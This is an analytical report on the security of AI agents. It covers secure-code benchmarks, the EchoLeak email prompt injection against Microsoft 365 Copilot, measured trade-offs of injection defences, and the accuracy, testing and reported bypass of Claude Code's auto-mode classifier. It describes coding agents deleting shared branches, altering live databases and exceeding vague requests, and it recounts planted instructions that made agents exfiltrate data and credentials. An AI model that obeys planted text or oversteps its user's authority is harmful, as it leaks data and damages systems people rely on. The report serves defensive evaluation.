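Code that passes a benchmark's security tests resists the attacks in those tests, but it may contain other flaws. SusVibes has an average of 3.5 security tests per task, built around a known flaw. The true share of secure programs is therefore probably lower than the joint score.

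The number of attempts also matters. Lin and colleagues define a joint score, J@*k*, as the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts passes both the functional and the security tests. On CWEval, the small open model GPT-OSS scored 53.6% with one attempt and 75.6% with five. A developer benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which one is secure.

Identifying the secure programs can cost far more than generating the code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each, but that finding them would take about $7,800 of human review because someone has to read every solution. Compagna puts the cost of the whole run at $672. Endor Labs has an interest in a high estimate, but the reasoning is sound. If about four in ten working programs are secure and all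 the working programs look finished, a reviewer can't skip any.

Lin and colleagues separate five properties: functional correctness, security, operational reliability, the provenance of the evidence and the authority of the agent. Compagna's results show why reliability and provenance need their own categories. GPT-6 Astra ran into the one-hour time limit 29 times and Fable 5.1 never did, but the joint scores do not show this difference in reliability. Provenance matters because a remembered repair is no evidence that a model will protect a new program, and it also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 5 at first had a higher joint score than Fable 5.1, 46.4% against 41.3%. After Compagna removed solutions that the models had copied or remembered from the published repairs, Opus 5 fell to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 to 37.4%.

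Authority is what the agent is allowed to do with code. The survey's scale runs from reading and explaining code, through proposing changes and working in an isolated environment, to changing shared projects or live systems. An error rate that is tolerable when a person reviews each proposal may be unacceptable when the agent installs the code itself. Lin and colleagues conclude that a system needs an assurance case with evidence suited to its task, and that no single benchmark score can replace that case.

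### Whether human code is any safer

People write insecure code too, and every SusVibes task comes from a mistake that a human programmer made. Zhao and colleagues selected only features that somebody had got wrong, so the original programmers would score 0% for security on these tasks. The benchmark therefore can't be used to compare the security of human and AI-written code. It also doesn't measure how often models introduce flaws into features that programmers got right the first time.

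Some direct but weak evidence comes from a study by Chong and colleagues, described in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026), that compared C programs written by GPT-4o with human ones. Automated analysis found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to programming puzzles and 7.1% more in its versions of standard algorithms. These differences are small, and such analysis flags suspicious patterns without proving that an attack would work. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

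A fair comparison would give people and current models the same new tasks, with the same time and tools, before anyone knew where the flaws were. It would also have to include code review, because even if a model made no more mistakes per program than a person, vibe coding could put more mistakes into use. Users who vibe code accept more code and read less of it.

### Machine-checked proofs for ordinary software

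AI can also help find flaws. On LSCBench, the best model produced secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six models did so for 198. This suggests that a second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes. However, Livshits argues that AI reviewers and automated attackers will keep missing rare flaws that appear only under a long chain of conditions. An AI reviewer that finds nothing may have missed a flaw that an attacker with a better model or more time could find later.

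Formal verification, which researchers used on the ACAS Xu networks, can cover every input in a stated range, but for ordinary software it has taken an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first repaired bugs it had found. A computer can check each step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

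The proofs guarantee less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" might suggest. For example, the proof for a library for RISC-V processors shows that single-threaded test programs, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or every way an application might use the library. The seL4 proof established the much stronger result that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, so the 20 person-years it took are not directly comparable with the effort spent on these libraries.

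Even so, this greatly reduces the effort needed for assurance. Attackers often exploit memory errors in software written in languages such as C, and showing that no input in a range can cause one is much stronger evidence of security than passing a few security tests. When developers verify a library, the many programs that use it can also benefit.

Formal verification still requires someone to decide what to prove. Livshits doubts that it suits vibe coding unless it is fully automatic, because developers otherwise have to confirm specifications and settle unclear cases, and those who habitually accept every change will do this badly. Livshits describes a system called Astrogator that translates a user's request into a precise form the user can check. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, leaving a person to deal with the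 rest.

A proof that the upload routine has no memory errors would not have stopped the attack, because the routine handles memory correctly even as it overwrites the wrong file. A proof could rule out the attack if the developer first specified that every upload must stay inside its folder. Some rules like this can be written once and applied to every program that saves files. Others, such as which customer may see which invoice, depend on the business, so its developers have to write them down before a computer can check them.

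## Office assistants that read outside mail: finished tasks against data leaks

An office assistant built on a language model can be open to attack even when its code works as intended, because it is designed to read messages from strangers. This differs from the upload routine, which was open to attack because its code lacked a check.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions and drafts documents using their company's data. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak that data by sending an employee a single email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

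*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an employee receives an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it, Copilot could follow those instructions and send confidential details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in a document, web page or message, and a language model treats it as an instruction.

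Copilot could draw on emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot already had a detector for planted instructions and restrictions on what its answers could contain, but Aim's attack got past all of them. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw's official severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

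Microsoft released a first fix in April 2025, but new problems appeared in May, The Decoder reported. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. It said that no customers had been affected.

Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak that also began with an email but needed a click. Researchers found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed at least two more flaws through which Copilot could reveal information (*CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*), and again customers did not have to do anything.

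### Three useful abilities that make a leak possible

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, but also prevents some of the work people want the assistant to do. The assistant can't summarise an inbox without reading outside mail, answer a question about a project without private files, or reply to a customer or show a picture from another website without a way to send data out.

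According to TechRepublic, Aim's researchers stressed that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. That is a sound security rule, but much office work involves using internal data to answer outside email. For example, a customer may ask when an order will ship, and the answer is in an internal file. Microsoft reportedly added options that keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

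File permissions did not prevent the leak because Copilot used the employee's own permissions. The permission check tested whether the employee could read a file, but not whether the request came from the employee or from a stranger's email.

More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. A business whose staff wanted quick answers from their mail and files could easily adopt it without discussing how much of that convenience it would give up to keep data from leaking.

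### Why a language model has no firm boundary

An assistant joins its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A developer can put labels between the parts, but the labels are tokens too. The model may have learned to use them, but nothing forces it to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt.

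Older technologies had similar problems, and engineers solved them by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so people could control a switch by whistling into the phone. In the 1980s the industry moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which a visitor could type part of a command into a form. Programmers now fix the command first and insert the visitor's text afterwards, so the database treats that text only as data.

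SQL injection can be fixed because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that ordinary language has no such grammar. An NCSC official quoted in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was.

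A perfect boundary would also make the assistant less useful. If a user asks it to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar, the assistant has to let a stranger's text influence what it does.

### Four kinds of defence and what they give up

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, measured how much function several defences cost. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks, which the researchers combined with planted instructions to make 949 attacked tasks. In 929 of these the attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as sending money. These are the results for the simpler defences and for CapLite, the researchers' own system, averaged over eight models:

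| Defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack | Successful attacks out of 7,432 | Tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 37.4% | 1,258 | 32,500 |
| Detector | 26.7% | 19.5% | 224 | 23,000 |
| Marking untrusted text | 43.7% | 36.7% | 1,229 | 30,000 |
| Repeating the user's request | 47.6% | 40.3% | 969 | 83,100 |
| Choosing the tools in advance | 32.7% | 31.2% | 226 | 11,100 |
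| CapLite | 25.6% | 26.1% | 0 | 16,200 |

A detector, which is a classifier that looks for planted instructions, stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks, but with it in place the agents finished far fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them. False alarms are a particular problem in an office, where honest mail is full of requests such as "please send the signed contract to our lawyer". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that many reject a whole message or task over one suspicious passage.

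Marking surrounds outside text with special characters, or encodes it, to signal to the model that the text is untrusted. It caused little loss of functionality but stopped only 29 of the 1,258 attacks. Repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text worked better and caused no loss of functionality, but it used two and a half times as many tokens.

Limiting tools means deciding which ones the agent may use based on the user's request, before the agent reads anything. This stopped about as many attacks as the detector, with a smaller loss of function. The loss depends on how well the model predicts which tools it will need. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, tested the same method on GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model than most of these, and task completion fell by only 2 points. But an agent that answers mail still needs a tool for sending it, which an attacker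 can also use.

The fourth defence separates a planner, which never reads untrusted text, from a reader, which cannot act. CapLite works in four steps:

1. The planner sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It commits to every action that will change something, and leaves blanks for details it has to look up.
2. The reader searches mail and files for those details.
3. A third component fills each blank by choosing from the values the reader found.
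4. Ordinary code allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what it affects.

Planted text can mislead the reader, but it cannot add an action or change a recipient. The drawback is that the agent has to ask the user before sending a report to "whoever asked for it yesterday". Nobody answered such questions in the tests, so these tasks counted as failures.

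CapLite does not control a message's wording. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker, the recipient is legitimate, but the reply could in principle still contain something it shouldn't. CapLite also doesn't stop planted text from putting a false sentence into the agent's answer to its user. The attack count excludes the 20 attacked tasks where this was the attacker's goal.

### How many finished tasks a successful attack buys

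Xu and colleagues also compared CapLite with four stronger defences on 15 open-weight models. Thirteen have 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two have 32 and 35 billion. They ran 929 attacked tasks per model, for a total of 13,935 trials per defence.

In all four rival defences, the agent's own model writes rules or a plan that ordinary code then enforces. In Progent, the model writes rules for which tool calls to allow. In IPIGuard it writes a graph of planned calls, and in DRIFT it writes a planned sequence of calls with a checklist. In CaMeL it writes a program, and CaMeL tracks where every value in it came from.

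| Defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

In 1,000 attacked tasks, DRIFT finishes about 59 more than CapLite and lets through about 15 attacks. That is about four extra finished tasks for each successful attack. The same ratio is 2.4 for Progent and 2.1 for IPIGuard.

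The ratio of four extra tasks per data leak, which hardly anyone would accept, assumes that every task is under attack. If only one task in 1,000 is attacked, DRIFT finishes about 4,900 more tasks than CapLite for each successful attack, and Progent finishes about 3,200 more. That might be acceptable to a small shop but not to a hospital. Attackers also control how often they attack, so an assistant that becomes known as an easy target may be attacked more often than this low rate assumes.

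Results differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. DRIFT finished fewer than 10% of attacked tasks on four of the models, but 73.6% on Qwen3.5-9B, where it let through 12 attacks in 929. CapLite finished 33.2% on that model. Even with every task under attack, DRIFT finished about 31 more tasks than CapLite there for each attack it let through. A company therefore needs figures for the model it plans to use.

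Separating planning from reading may also reduce the number of finished tasks less when the planner is better. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of trials on one of the small models. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's developers showing that with OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, it finished 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. Even on the 35-billion-parameter model, though, CapLite finished only 46.2% of tasks under attack, against 77.9% with no defence. Its plans cannot repeat a step for every record or change course depending on what the reader finds.

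CapLite uses the fewest tokens per finished task of these defences, at about 59,000, compared with 81,000 for DRIFT, 156,000 for Progent and 344,000 for CaMeL. The undefended agent uses 56,000. These figures are tokens per trial divided by the share of tasks finished under attack. A defence can also use few resources because it refuses tasks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Progent took only 79% as long as an undefended agent because it often refused early, and it finished fewer than 30% of the tasks.

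### How a single score hides the trade

Wen and colleagues rank defences by "defense quality", the share of tasks finished without an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. Their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini include:

| Defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Attacks that fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 99.2% | 63.9 |
| None | 63.5% | 69.3% | 44.1 |
| Marking untrusted text | 59.9% | 64.8% | 38.8 |
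| ProtectAI's detector | 40.6% | 93.2% | 37.9 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 100% | 30.0 |

Marking and the detector get almost the same score, although attacks succeed five times as often with marking. An agent with no defence scores far above CaMeL, which stopped every attack. A buyer who saw only the last column might conclude that an agent is better off without a defence.

Multiplying the two rates gives leaks and unfinished tasks relative weights that nobody stated. Near the detector's figures, one more successful attack per 100 attempts lowers the score as much as 0.44 fewer finished tasks per 100 would, so a leak counts less than half as much as an unfinished task. The score also doesn't account for how often attacks happen, because one rate is measured without attacks and the other only under attack.

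Xu and colleagues use a different single score, tasks finished under attack per thousand tokens, which leaves out successful attacks. CapLite scores highest among the defences they rank this way, but the undefended agent scores higher than CapLite.

AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, shows that a better design can improve both task completion and security. An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads in its working memory, so a planted instruction can influence the model at every later step. In tasks with four tool calls, 61% of attacks that began at the first call succeeded, compared with 15% of those that began at the second. AgentSys has a temporary helper read each document and return only the fields the main agent asked for in advance, such as a name and an address, so the rest of the document never enters the main agent's memory.

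In AgentSys, a second model checks any action the helper proposes, and the system removes suspicious passages from the document only if that model flags the action. When the researchers removed passages from every document instead, successful attacks fell from 0.78% to 0.18%, but finished tasks fell from 64.4% to 50.9%. The developers chose to remove passages only after a flag, but a bank might accept fewer finished tasks in exchange for fewer successful attacks.

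### Testing with attackers who adapt

These security figures come mainly from fixed attacks that researchers wrote before testing the defence. A real attacker can find out which defence a company uses, try an attack, see what happens and try again. Narisetty and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the twelve had reported attack success close to zero. They included marking, several detectors and models trained to ignore planted instructions.

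A detector stops far fewer attacks when the attacker is skilled, but its false alarms reduce functionality just as much. The detector may still be worth using against careless attackers, who are probably more common.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost, so the single-attempt rate is a poor measure of whether an office is safe.

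No attack on CapLite succeeded in 13,935 trials. By the rule of three, this would put its failure rate below about 1 in 4,600 if the trials were independent and real attackers used the same methods. CapLite's design is better evidence of its security, because ordinary code checks each action whether or not the model has been fooled. Xu and colleagues also tested two attacks written to target CapLite's own rules, with no successes in 272 trials.

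Adaptive tests matter more for defences that rely partly on a model's judgment. Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys with an attack written for it, and then with a program that rewrote its attacks after each failure. The attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43% with the first and 2.06% with the second, which reached 6.9% in the banking tasks. These rates are low, but the increase in banking is large for tasks where a mistake costs money.

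Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes agent-security tools, tested Progent with a small open model. Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but finished tasks also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed to deceive the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their disguised instructions may have been less persuasive to the agent, so this low rate is only weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker.

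Fixed tests also tend to give the attacker an obvious goal, such as calling a tool the task doesn't need. A subtler attacker might leave the agent's plan alone and change the amount of a payment. Wang and colleagues found that Progent and another strong defence stopped nearly all attempts to switch tools, but did little better than no defence when planted text changed a value or corrupted a comparison, which left the resulting action looking legitimate.

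### Designing the system and the model together

The benchmarks can make defences look more functional, as well as more secure, than they are. Wang and colleagues classified 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed as unable to handle tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a configuration file. But *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or its permissions. A defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance therefore blocks few of the benchmark's tasks, but it could block a much larger share of the tasks in an office.

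Xiang and colleagues give an example in which a fixed rule can block a legitimate payment or allow a manipulated one. CaMeL allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay a legitimate bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account details come from the invoice. If a user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, the rule approves the recipient but doesn't check the amount, which an attacker could have planted.

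They conclude that a useful agent must be able to change its plan, and that a model will have to judge some of those changes because nobody can write a rule for every case. They would protect that model by restricting what it sees and decides. Suppose an agent can't fetch last week's sales because the billing service has moved to a new address. The planner proposes using the new address, and a second model sees only the user's task and the proposed change, not the web page the address came from. Developers could then train the second model for this narrow judgment, which is easier than training it to resist malicious text in any task.

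Xu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Rules written by the agents' own models let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and larger models did not write better rules. When the researchers let CapLite's planner add actions after reading, it finished about 9 more of every 1,000 attacked tasks and let through 7 attacks. That gain is too small to justify the attacks, though the benchmark probably understates it because so few of its tasks need a new plan. CapLite's planner also received the raw text, which Xiang and colleagues want to prevent.

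AgentSys is closer to the proposal by Xiang and colleagues, since its checking model sees the user's request and a list of tool calls but no documents. Xiao is an author of both papers. AgentSys's low attack rates suggest that the approach can work, although a field such as a name can still carry a planted sentence to the main agent. Xiang and colleagues accept that a design relying on a model's judgment cannot guarantee security, and argue that human assistants fall for tricks too. That comparison is limited, because an attacker who finds an email that fools one copy of an AI assistant can send it to every company that uses the same assistant.

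## Letting a coding agent act without asking: Claude Code's auto mode

A coding agent can do serious damage even when nobody attacks it. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's incident log includes cases in which Claude deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. In these cases, the agent was trying to help but did more than the person wanted.

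Claude Code can prevent much of this by asking a person to approve each action, but that person has to stay at the computer and keep clicking. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model decides which actions may go ahead. It became the default on several plans in August and is now the default on all of them, for sessions started in a terminal or in VS Code. Many programmers therefore work under this tradeoff without having chosen it.

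### Four ways to supervise the agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out four choices:

- Ask before each action. Claude Code stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or refuses.
- Isolate the agent. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and the agent works mostly without interruption inside those limits.
- Skip all checks. The user starts Claude Code with a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously", and every action runs.
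- Let a classifier decide. This is auto mode.

Asking for permission is less safe than it sounds because it leads to approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the prompts.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox is a true runtime guard because ordinary code enforces its limits whatever the model does. Anthropic says it has to restrict both file and network access, since an agent with an open network connection could send out private keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox. The drawback is upkeep, because someone has to configure each new tool and many tasks need the network.

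A sandbox can also have gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic has since closed this route.

Auto mode's classifier also checks the agent while it runs, but it is itself a learned component, with its own misses and false alarms.

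### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that match a rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review them with version control.
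3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

Claude Code suspends any user rule broad enough to let almost any program run. Many users had already given up safety for speed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to be suspended. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off.

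The second tier saves time by skipping a check, but this leaves a gap in what the classifier covers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.8% of the state-changing actions in its tests were file edits that the classifier did not check. When the usual command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect.

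The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model processes the same information again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

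The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, which might mislead it, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate detector scans those files and pages. This makes the classifier harder to attack but worse at catching honest mistakes. If Claude cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whose job that is. Anthropic accepted this loss of safety in return for security.

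Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked ones users had plainly asked for.

### About 780 wrongful blocks for each extra miss

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full pipeline. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The table adds the expected number of errors if 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, which is an assumption:

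| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Wrongful blocks per 10,000 actions | Misses per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 849 | 0.66 |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 1.7 |

The reasoning stage avoids 809 wrongful blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action, a ratio of about 780 to one before rounding. Anthropic's choice therefore makes sense for someone who considers a missed dangerous action less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. If 100 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, that threshold falls to about 77.

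A wrongful block usually leads to one retry. If each retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours. Deleting a colleague's work or a customer's data can easily do more harm than that delay, so by this comparison alone, the fast filter looks better.

But wrongful blocks also count toward the limit of 20 blocks per session. With the fast filter alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions and go back to manual prompts, which people tend to approve without reading. With the full pipeline, it would take about 5,000. This is a strong argument for the reasoning stage, though it depends on how badly people review prompts.

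The 17% is also imprecise. It corresponds to 9 of the 52 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The difference between the two settings rests on only five or six cases. If the reasoning stage wrongly released 5 of the 52, its true rate of doing so could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and the exchange rate could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,900. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.)

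The tradeoff also depends on the kind of danger. On 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out, the fast filter missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. With the same assumed share of dangerous actions, the full pipeline wrongly blocks about 2,100 fewer actions than the fast filter for each extra attempt it misses.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted too little evidence that the user had approved the action. A user who asks to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

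### How often people catch a dangerous command

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. Before changing the default, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running anything dangerous.

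The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those.

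The study is good evidence that approving commands out of habit is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about programmers working on a database they are responsible for, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped both the testers and the classifier. The classifier has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user meant.

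By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful person would also approve, so the high rate is only weak evidence that users approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. They may reject a plan because it is unhelpful rather than dangerous, but they evidently read it. Users may therefore give more attention to a few questions about what the agent intends to do than to dozens about individual commands.

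### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

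These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, 10,000 manual sessions would contain about 6 with serious harm, and 10,000 auto mode sessions about 7. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode's advantage would hold across all sessions.

People also chose their own mode during those months, and some kept manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll and software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to check each action when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm, which makes manual approval look worse than it is. Assigning the mode at random would make the comparison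 fairer.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

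The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging, since Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. But Anthropic's article doesn't give the rate of wrongful blocks before and after, so part of the improvement may come from stricter blocking. The 89% in the tester study is also reported without these rates.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of the coding agent Codex, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

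If all 720 attempts were independent, the absence of any successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% (1 in 240) by the rule of three. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper bound to about 4% (1 in 24). Both bounds apply only to attacks like these, which their designers had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

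The test also provides almost no information about auto mode itself. With all checks off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, or less than one success in 720 attempts, so the success rate would probably have been close to zero without the classifier.

Less than three weeks after Anthropic published these results, a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs. Willison (2026) reports the bypass in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, and Crosley explains it in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Willison concludes that an agent that might attract an attacker is safe only in a sandbox.

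A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes also has little evidence of an attack when the attacker has tricked the user into giving the harmful instruction. In February 2026, before auto mode existed, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmless-looking prompt that told Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

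### How the miss rate changes with the request

Ji and colleagues published the first independent evaluation in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, and deliberately left the limits of each task unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have meant. The classifier missed 70% of such actions even when it checked them. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tests contain very different work.

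Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the exercise in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two rival products. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that could easily be chance. It was also inconsistent, and when the researchers submitted the same 24 forbidden actions twice more, it blocked 14 one time and 8 the other.

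Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allows it to delete only files that belong to that user, but nobody told the agent or the classifier about this limit.

The researchers added one sentence to each request to state the limits, for example that the agent may delete only development environment files belonging to Alex and to a particular component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%.

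| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or out-of-bounds actions missed | Harmless or permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, commands planted in the tester study | 11% | Not given |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, actions the classifier saw | 70% | 32% |
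| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with limits stated | 8% | 2% |

A miss rate for auto mode therefore means little without a description of the requests. The rate is low for actions that are obviously dangerous or clearly unrequested, and high for tasks whose limits the user never wrote down. A company can estimate which group its work resembles by checking how often its programmers specify whose files, which environment and which branch they mean.

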